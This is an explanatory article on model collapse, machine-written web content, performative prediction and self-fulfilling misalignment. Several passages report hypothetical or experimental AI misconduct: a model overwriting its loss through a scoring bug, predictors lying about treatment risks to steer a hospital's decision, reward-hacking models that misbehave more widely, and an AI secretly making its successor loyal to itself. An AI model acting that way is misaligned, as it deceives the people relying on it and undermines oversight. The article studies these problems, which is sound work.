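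With infinitely many samples, each model would match its predecessor exactly. Every distribution would then be a fixed point, just as every number was a fixed point for the looping state with no reward and no discount. With finite samples, random sampling error keeps changing the model until only one word is left. A word that started with a probability of 20% has a 20% chance of being the one left. Chance determines much of what is lost here, whereas repeated self-distillation removes the same weak patterns every time.

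A neural network doesn't give any word a probability of exactly zero, so a lost word can return. But its new frequency comes from the probability the network assigned it, and no longer from text that people wrote.

### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, July 2024) made "model collapse" a familiar phrase. It describes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare events, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

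The experiment started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then continued each 64-token block of the training articles for another 64 tokens. The next model trained on these continuations and generated its own, and so on for several generations. The experiment was run five times.

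When the later training sets contained none of the original text, the models still learned part of the task but performed worse. Shumailov and colleagues report the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, describe the perplexity as rising at first and then settling 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

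Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. The generated text repeated many phrases, so the researchers tried penalizing repetition. This made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

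The experiment shows that the problem can appear within a few generations, but it is an imperfect simulation of the web. It used beam search to generate text, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this probably caused some of the loss of variety. But every continuation started from a real passage, so some outside information entered each round even when no original text remained among the targets. A fully closed loop might therefore have done worse.

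### Keeping the old data

Old web text stays online when companies train new models, so model output adds to it rather than replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with each round when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept it all.

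Keeping all the earlier data also means training on more data, which might have explained the difference. In a control experiment, the synthetic dataset grew just as fast but replaced the old one each time. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Sampling at a lower temperature made the decline faster. The "real" data in these experiments was TinyStories, which was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison is still valid, but the text was unusually simple and uniform.

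The results were less clear-cut for pictures of faces, where keeping the old pictures slowed the decline but did not stop it. The image generator gradually stopped producing details such as glasses.

A model that estimates a single number shows why old data helps. Let each batch of data have an average that misses its source by an independent random error, and call these errors $e_1, e_2, e_3$ and so on. The first model learns from a real batch, so its estimate is off by $e_1$. It then generates a batch whose average is off by $e_1+e_2$. A second model that trains on both batches takes the average of the two and is off by $e_1+e_2/2$. Continuing in this way, the error after $n$ rounds is

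$$e_1+\frac{e_2}{2}+\frac{e_3}{3}+\dots+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its error counts for less. If all the errors have the same variance $v$, the expected squared error is

$$v\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)\le v\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64\,v$$

If each batch replaces the last, nothing dilutes the errors and the total is $nv$.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved this bound for linear regression with $d$ input variables and $T$ data points per round, where $v=\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are independent and have equal variance, and that $T$ is at least $d+2$. Every round reuses the same inputs, adds the same number of synthetic points and has the same noise variance, and the original data are never removed from the training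 set.

The table gives the expected squared error in the one-number example, as a multiple of $v$. The last column shows a case the theorem doesn't cover, in which every round after the first adds a new real batch alongside the synthetic one.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything | Keep everything and add new real data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
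| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.03 |

Keeping all the data stops the error from growing without limit, even though the real share of the data falls towards zero. But only new real data can correct $e_1$, the error in the original batch. Synthetic data still raises the error in the last column, which is 0.21 but would have been 0.10 with ten real batches alone.

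### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about whether this is good news partly because they define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any loss compared with training on real data alone as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. The "keep everything" column shows collapse only in the first sense. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that models trained this way end up worse than a model trained only on real data.

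In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training on synthetic pictures and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse.

Definitions of collapse based on average error can also miss a loss of variety, or attribute to it an error that has another cause. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each bell curve is fitted with the "unbiased" variance, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, the variance still shrinks to zero with certainty, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre wanders, not because the variance shrinks. Under maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$, the expected squared drift of the centre never exceeds the original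 variance. When $n = 100$, the choice between dividing by 99 and dividing by 100 therefore determines whether this model collapses under a definition that requires error to grow without limit, though nearly all the variety is lost in both cases.

Researchers agree more that replacing all data in every round is unrealistic. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real developers keep old data, improve their filtering over time and train on more data. Meta's Llama models, for example, went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in two generations. They conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare material. They also discuss objections, including that these trends may not last. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so their assessment of it isn't independent.

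Developers usually train on a selection of the data they have, a case the bound doesn't cover. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to stabilize in experiments with this setup, but that nobody has proved it does. Larger models and datasets may not help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which they made collapse worse.

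In the word-counting model, the expected number of rounds until only one word is left grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the stock of public text at about a quadrillion tokens and conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. This is reassuring about total collapse but much less so about rare facts, because a fact expected to appear once in the dataset has a 37% chance of being missing after one round, however large the dataset is.

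Synthetic data is also less dangerous when it doesn't come from a chain of models trained on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources.

### Can a model ignore its own text?

If developers could recognize machine-written text, they could leave it out of the training data. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, used an idealized game to study whether this would be enough. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known collection. In each round it reveals one string, and a generator answers with a string of its own. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its answers are valid and new.

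Without replay, the adversary may reveal only valid strings. With replay, it may also reveal anything the generator wrote earlier, including mistakes. (In *TiC-LM*, "replay" means mixing in older crawls.) If the generator guesses the string "7" and "7" later appears in the data, it may be a valid string or only a replayed guess. Discarding every string that matches an earlier guess would remove the mistakes, but it would also remove valid strings that the generator guessed first.

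The effect of replay depends on how much the generator has to achieve.

| What the generator must do | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of distinct examples, whichever language it faces | None, and it needs no more examples than before |
| Succeed after a number of examples that depends on the language | Can make success impossible for an infinite collection of languages, but not for a finite one |
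| Succeed eventually, after seeing every valid string | None if the languages can be put in a numbered list, but can make success impossible for larger collections |
| Eventually name a whole language that contains only valid strings | Can make success impossible even for a finite collection |

In the easiest case, the generator limits what it writes at the start, so that its guesses can't fill the data before it has seen enough real examples. This resembles what developers try to do with watermarks and data cleaning, and the theorems show that such filtering has limits even when the generator has a full record of what it wrote. But the generator only has to produce valid new strings to win the game, and it could do that while ignoring almost all of a language, so we can't learn much from these results about the loss of rare words.

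### How much of the web is machine-written

The most careful estimate so far, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The paper sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of text from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026.

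These figures cover all the pages on the web at a given time, both old and new. Estimates for newly written text are patchier. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. They also cite counts by the company Graphite, in which the machine-written share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even when that share is level, the machine-written share of all pages can keep rising as new pages join older ones that people wrote.

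Every such number depends on the detector. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of the rest, the true share $p$ is

$$p=\frac{f-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

Visokay and colleagues mainly used an open detection model from Pangram. To measure false alarms, they ran it on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On a standard test set, it caught 72% of English text that was entirely machine-written. If it flags 27% of English pages, the formula gives a true share of 33%, close to the 32.8% that their fuller statistical model gives for English-only pages. If the detector actually catches 90% of machine-written text, the formula gives only 26%.

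The published range of 22.9% to 24.4% looks too narrow, because the detector's success rate on English text varied from 66% to 100% between test sets. In other languages, it caught only 36% of machine-written text in a test set from 2023 models. If it does better on current text, the estimate for non-English pages is too high. A second detector was meant to check the English pages independently, but the fitted model suggests that it could barely tell machine-written pages from human ones. Some biases lower the estimate instead, such as the two detectors' tendency to miss the same texts.

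Error rates also depend on who wrote the text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Newer tools can do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors raised very few false alarms on essays written before ChatGPT, though many more when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use.

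The share of machine-written text in training data can be lower than the quarter found across web pages, because a developer who favours well-known sources will collect less of it. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% from the most-linked ones, and on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of American government and university pages.

### Selection, editing and fresh events

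Much of this text has also passed through human hands, which can make it more useful than a random sample from a model. Suppose a model's drafts are right 40% of the time. A reader publishes 90% of the correct drafts and 60% of the wrong ones, and the next model learns to write what was published. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct draft by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=\frac{0.9}{0.6}\cdot\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

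Accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, 60% and 69% because the reader, though a poor judge here, is still a little more likely to pass a correct draft than a wrong one. A majority vote would have lowered accuracy from the same starting point. A verifier that runs code also selects drafts, but makes far fewer mistakes than the reader.

Selection can also make things worse. If readers share 90% of the wrong drafts because they are more exciting, and only 60% of the correct ones, accuracy falls from 40% to 31%, 23% and then 16% over three rounds. If a reader rejects half of the drafts that contain an unusual word and none of the others, that word's share roughly halves each round, so it disappears much faster than it would by chance.

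Choosing between drafts adds little information. Picking one of eight adds at most three bits, however long the drafts are, because three yes-or-no answers can identify it. If none of the eight contains the right date, choosing among them can't add it. An editor who looks the date up can add it, and can also bring back a word the model has stopped using.

A machine-written page can still contain facts about new events that no model could have worked out from its training data. If a reporter attends a council meeting and has a model turn her notes into an article, a detector may flag the page as machine-written, but the result of the vote came from the meeting. Detectors also don't count text that people write themselves in response to models, even when it repeats a model's mistake. The share of machine-written pages is therefore only a rough guide to how much outside information the web is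 losing.

### When retraining on its own actions corrects a model

A model's own output can even be the most useful data for training it, if something outside the model supplies the results. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn to predict what people or programs do and then act on those predictions.

One of their examples is a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. If players choose at random, one in eight plays three diamonds and wins. Half start with a heart, and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. So only a third of the winners started with a diamond, and a model trained on these players to imitate winners will start with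 a diamond only a third of the time.

The model predicts its data perfectly but still plays badly. Most of the random players who started with a diamond later spoiled their chances with a heart. The model wouldn't, because every winner who started with a diamond went on to play two more. If it trains on its own games and again imitates the winners, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, with the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit, and small models trained on simple games also improved. But retraining can only strengthen moves that the model sometimes makes. If no player had ever chosen three diamonds, a model that gave that sequence no probability would never find it.

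Their other example is a model that imitates an expert share trader. The expert knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, but the records show only the trades and the profits. The model learns that buying always makes a profit and so does selling. When it trades, it can only guess which to do, but it expects to make money every time. A language model can make a similar mistake when it guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then treats the name in its own text as evidence that the guess was right.

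Retraining the model on its own trades corrects its predictions of profit, because the market determines the results and half of the trades lose money. The model still can't predict which shares will rise. But if the model also wrote the results, it would record a profit after each trade, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

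## Text prediction that changes what is later written

A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a model's share-price forecast has almost no effect on the market if it stays private, but it can move the price if thousands of investors read it. Newspapers then report the new price, and the next model trains on their reports. People may have written every word of those reports, and all of it may be true, but the first model helped cause the events they describe.

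### A forecast that helps to cause a shortage

Suppose a language model publishes a monthly forecast of the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry. When drivers read a high figure, they fill their tanks early. With no forecast the chance is 0.2, and with a published forecast of $p$ it is

$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

The local paper reports each shortage. After the model has made the same forecast for many months, the developers retrain it on these reports, and its next forecast matches the frequency of shortages in them.

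A first forecast of 0.2 is followed by 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and a first forecast of 0.9 by 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586. Both sequences approach 0.5, the only solution of $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$. The looping state in the first section had an equation of the same form, with the reward in place of 0.2 and the discount in place of 0.6. In that case the training code used the model's estimate to compute the target, whereas here the estimate affects the target through what the drivers do.

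A forecast of 0.5 is accurate because the stations run dry in half of all months, so someone who checked the forecasts against the news would find no error. Without the forecast, the stations would run dry in a fifth of months.

A model trained only on months with no published forecast will learn to predict 0.2, which is correct for those months. Publishing that forecast raises the true chance to 0.32.

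### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation a general framework. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes that follows when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on an outcome $z$. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the outcomes it brings about:

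$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

It is optimal if no other model would do better on the outcomes that the other model would bring about:

$$\theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Stable models are the fixed points of retraining. They need not be optimal, and the petrol forecast is an extreme case. Its average squared error is

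$$\bigl(p-R(p)\bigr)^2 + R(p)\bigl(1-R(p)\bigr) = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

The first term on the left measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and the second how unpredictable the event remains.

| Published forecast | True chance of a shortage | Average squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

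The only forecast that matches the true chance of a shortage gets the worst expected score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the best, although the chance of a shortage is 0.2 after the first and 0.8 after the second. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

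The stable and optimal forecasts are closer together when feedback is weaker. If the drivers' response were $0.2 + 0.2p$, the stable forecast would be 0.25 and the optimal one about 0.17. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two forecasts is at most proportional to the strength of the feedback.

They also prove when repeated retraining converges. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

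Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the distribution of outcomes moves when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least $\gamma$, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the condition makes retraining a contraction with a single stable point. For the petrol forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, so each round shrinks the distance to 60% of what it was.

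If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and their risk falls to 20%, but a model retrained to predict 20% withholds the care and their risk returns to 90%. No forecast is accurate, and retraining alternates between 90% and 20%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care.

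The sudden change at 70% rules out an accurate forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) credits Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon with the first proof that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, the curve of outcome against forecast starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so a continuous curve must meet the line where the two are equal. But retraining may not reach that point. If a forecast of $p$ makes the outcome's probability $1-p$, the accurate forecast is 0.5, but a model that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever.

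The convergence theorem does not apply to language models, because a neural network's loss does not curve upward everywhere. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the theorem does not guarantee convergence if any one of its assumptions fails.

### Several accurate forecasts

When people react sharply to a forecast, more than one forecast can also be accurate. Suppose a model publishes the chance that a bank will fail. Depositors ignore any figure below 50%, and the bank then has a 10% chance of failing. At 50% or above, many of them withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would therefore be accurate.

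A forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run would be accurate and stable, and so would a forecast of 90%. A model that starts at 30% will retrain to 10%, and one that starts at 60% will retrain to 90%. The news reports in its training data are true in either case. Facts about the bank and its depositors limit the stable forecasts to these two, but the model's starting forecast determines which one it reaches, and therefore whether a run is likely.

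Both forecasts have an average squared error of 0.09. If a run made failure 95% likely, the accurate forecast after a run would have an average squared error of 0.0475. A predictor that chose its forecasts to get the best score would then choose the one that starts the run. Researchers disagree about whether training could produce such a predictor.

### Does training reward steering?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Pretraining on a fixed archive is not interactive, but it would become so if developers asked a model to name a promising material for solar cells and then trained it on papers about that material. Byrnes worried that a capable system trained this way might start to choose answers partly for their effect on its later training data.

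One reply was that gradient descent only moves a model toward the text in its training data. If the model predicts that the EU will pass potato laws and the text has corn laws, the update makes "corn" more likely, regardless of what predicting "potato" might have caused. Byrnes agreed that training would not reward manipulation as such, but thought that faulty reasoning could produce it. Suppose a system assigns X a high probability and Y a low one, then infers that predicting X would bring about Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, it is choosing its prediction based on what the prediction would cause.

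Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* gives a fuller argument that supervised training does not favour steering. Suppose a network could steer by answering one question slightly worse to make a later question much easier. The error on the first question would weaken the parts of the network that produced the worse answer, while success on the later question would strengthen only the parts that answered it. Steering could survive if the same parts gave both answers, but other parts could learn to give the easy answer without making the earlier error, and would displace them. Reinforcement learning differs because it is designed to credit actions for later rewards.

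In the petrol example, when the forecast is 0.6, the true chance is 0.56, so an ordinary update lowers the forecast. But the average error in the table falls as the forecast rises from 0.6 toward 1, so a learner that took the drivers' response into account would raise it. Ordinary training in effect puts a stop-gradient on that response. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses several methods of this kind and finds that they lead to accurate forecasts rather than the best-scoring ones. This supports Demski in simple cases, but it doesn't help with the bank example, which has two accurate forecasts.

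Wei Dai objected that training might produce a model with goals of its own, such as minimizing the number in the computer's memory that records its loss. A model with this goal would answer many kinds of questions well, so training would favour it. If it became capable enough, it might find an output that exploited a bug in the scoring program and overwrote the number. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training tends to produce goals that are simple to state in terms of the model's inputs, and a goal about a memory location is hard to state that way. Dai answered that with diverse enough data and enough computing power, the simpler goals would score worse.

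Demski accepted that his argument does not rule out this possibility. It shows only that the training rule does not reward a model for making later questions easier. Dai's worry, which remains speculative, is about what a trained model might do on a single question.

A 2023 post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, distinguishes several senses in which a language model can be short-sighted. Pretraining teaches a model to think ahead, since predicting a chess move may require working out the opponent's replies. It also rewards a model for doing work early in a text that helps it predict later words. In informal experiments, transformers modified to prevent this did almost as well as ordinary ones at 117 million parameters, but fell further behind at larger sizes. The post calls pretraining "consequence-blind" because the text already exists and the model's predictions can't affect it, so pretraining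 doesn't reward the model for trying to change the text.

According to the post, this only partly holds when earlier models have written or influenced the text, and it is unclear what follows. The petrol example suggests that even when old forecasts have affected the reports in the training data, each update treats those reports as fixed, so it still doesn't reward steering. A consequence-blind model can still be harmful, since accurately predicting a power-seeking person means producing power-seeking text.

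### Selection can reward what gradients ignore

Developers also choose between models, and this choice can reward steering even if no gradient does. Suppose a company tries two petrol forecasters. One always publishes 0.5 and has an average squared error of 0.25. The other always publishes 0.9 and has an average squared error of 0.218. If the company keeps the second because its error is lower, it keeps the less accurate forecaster, and the chance of a shortage rises to 74%.

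Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this effect. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. If its prediction for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it lowers the total over the two steps if the other number's variance is normally higher than that.

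In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. The learner's task is to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

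Learners that used plain gradient methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. But with large populations, the learners often sacrificed immediate performance for later gains, even though the loss and reward were unchanged.

Q-learning sometimes steered without looking ahead. With no outer selection and no weight on future rewards, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeats its last move, so it usually gets a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. It can then rate cooperation about as highly as defection, because it attributes the benefit of its previous move to the current one.

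As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This brought steering back to near its original level in both tests, though with small populations and frequent selection the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows that selection can speed up such changes but not how large they are on real platforms.

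Hudson lists other ways steering could arise without anyone training for it. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition might favour firms whose forecasts come true. A model might also learn from past data, which its forecasts could not affect, and then behave unpredictably once its forecasts can influence outcomes.

A later post by one of Krueger's team, *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, proposed running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. It contains no results and describes several difficulties. The test was designed for learning algorithms, so testers would have to explain the goal to a finished model in a prompt or fine-tune it on immediate rewards. A model that cooperated might only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. It might also recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in that text. One commenter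 suggested using an invented language to make imitation harder.

### Learning only from forecasts nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes the feedback from training. After the system produces an answer, a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. If people see the answer, the system gets no score. If the answer stays hidden, a program compares it with what happens and updates the system. The system therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It gains nothing by starting a bank run, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

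The main drawback in the petrol example is that the oracle correctly learns 0.2, but the figure is wrong as soon as anyone publishes it. People could correct it if they knew how drivers respond, but the months when the forecast is hidden don't show this. Training is also slow. If the draw hides one forecast in a hundred, a monthly forecast gives one training example about every eight years. Hiding more forecasts speeds up learning but leaves people without answers they may need.

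The method also requires that hidden answers affect nothing. Dai notes that his objection applies here too, since the scoring program still reads an answer that no person sees. Earlier published forecasts can also affect hidden months, for example if drivers have got into the habit of keeping their tanks full.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each possible response. The hospital could ask for one forecast of the patient's risk if the patient gets extra care and another if not. If people affect the outcome only by choosing whether to give that care, neither forecast can change the outcome it describes.

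But the predictor can now influence the choice. Suppose it earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Honest forecasts of 20% with care and 90% without would lead the hospital to give care, for an average score of

$$0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx -0.50$$

If the predictor claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds care. The outcome is then easier to predict, and the average score rises to

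$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$$

Nobody checks the predictor's lie, because no patient gets the care it described. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with one predictor if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict then raises all their scores equally, so no predictor gains from doing it. The hospital compares actions by the most favourable forecast for each. If one predictor falsely claims a 95% risk with care and the other honestly reports 20%, the hospital uses the 20% forecast and gives care. The dishonest predictor's own score averages about −2.41 and the honest one's −0.50, so after subtraction they receive −1.91 and +1.91.

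Hudson proves that honesty is always an equilibrium under this rule and that the hospital chooses the best action in every equilibrium. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form guarantee this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. If two models trained on the same text both mistakenly predicted that care was deadly, the hospital would withhold it and the error would go uncorrected, as in the stone game when the learner never visited a pile of 3. Occasional random choices would expose such errors. Hudson shows that these choices can be limited to actions the decision maker is willing to take, but a hospital would have to accept that some patients get the treatment that appears worse.

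The actions also have to be specific. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what they would order. A predictor could still steer them toward a cheap dish by forecasting that they won't enjoy the meal. More specific actions make a longer list, but if the list is repeatedly split in half, ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 actions.

So far the evidence comes from a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without the zero-sum rule, the predictor became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Unlike ordinary training, the experiment let gradients flow through the decision, so it shows that the rule counters a strong incentive to steer the decision, but not that ordinary predictors have that incentive.

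### Text about AI as a forecast of AI

Language models are trained partly on text that predicts how AI systems will behave. A model trained on many stories about deceptive AI, and then told that it is an AI assistant, might act deceptively too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9% of the documents. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

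The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no documents were written for them. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training.

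| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped a lot, including on questions that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them made no difference on the textbook questions and only a small difference on the others. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion about the questions. The filter's effect is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI does some harm, although the filter also removed a good deal of other information about AI.

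The researchers then trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, however, caused a lasting increase in bad actions.

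Timing mattered less for good examples. The rate after the later training was 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining and 13.2% when they were present throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

More specific documents may work on problems that general good examples don't solve. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways, and Tice and colleagues found that their good examples did not prevent this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Adding documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating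 and being a bad AI eliminated the wider misbehaviour. Training documents about an action thus seem to affect what a model learns from taking it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter warned for a similar reason that filtering could improve behaviour at first but leave a model with a stranger idea of what its actions mean.

These experiments test only the step from text to model. In the petrol example, the forecast also changed what the newspaper later reported. The equivalent here would be a model whose behaviour changed how people wrote about AI, and a successor trained on what they wrote. Tice and colleagues chose the added documents themselves, so their results can't show how strong this feedback is or where it would settle.

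It is also unclear how much pretraining matters in the most capable models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers pretraining a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with later training. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning in that later training, and their models were too small for long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* identifies the same gaps and examines whether the effects survive in frontier models after reasoning training.
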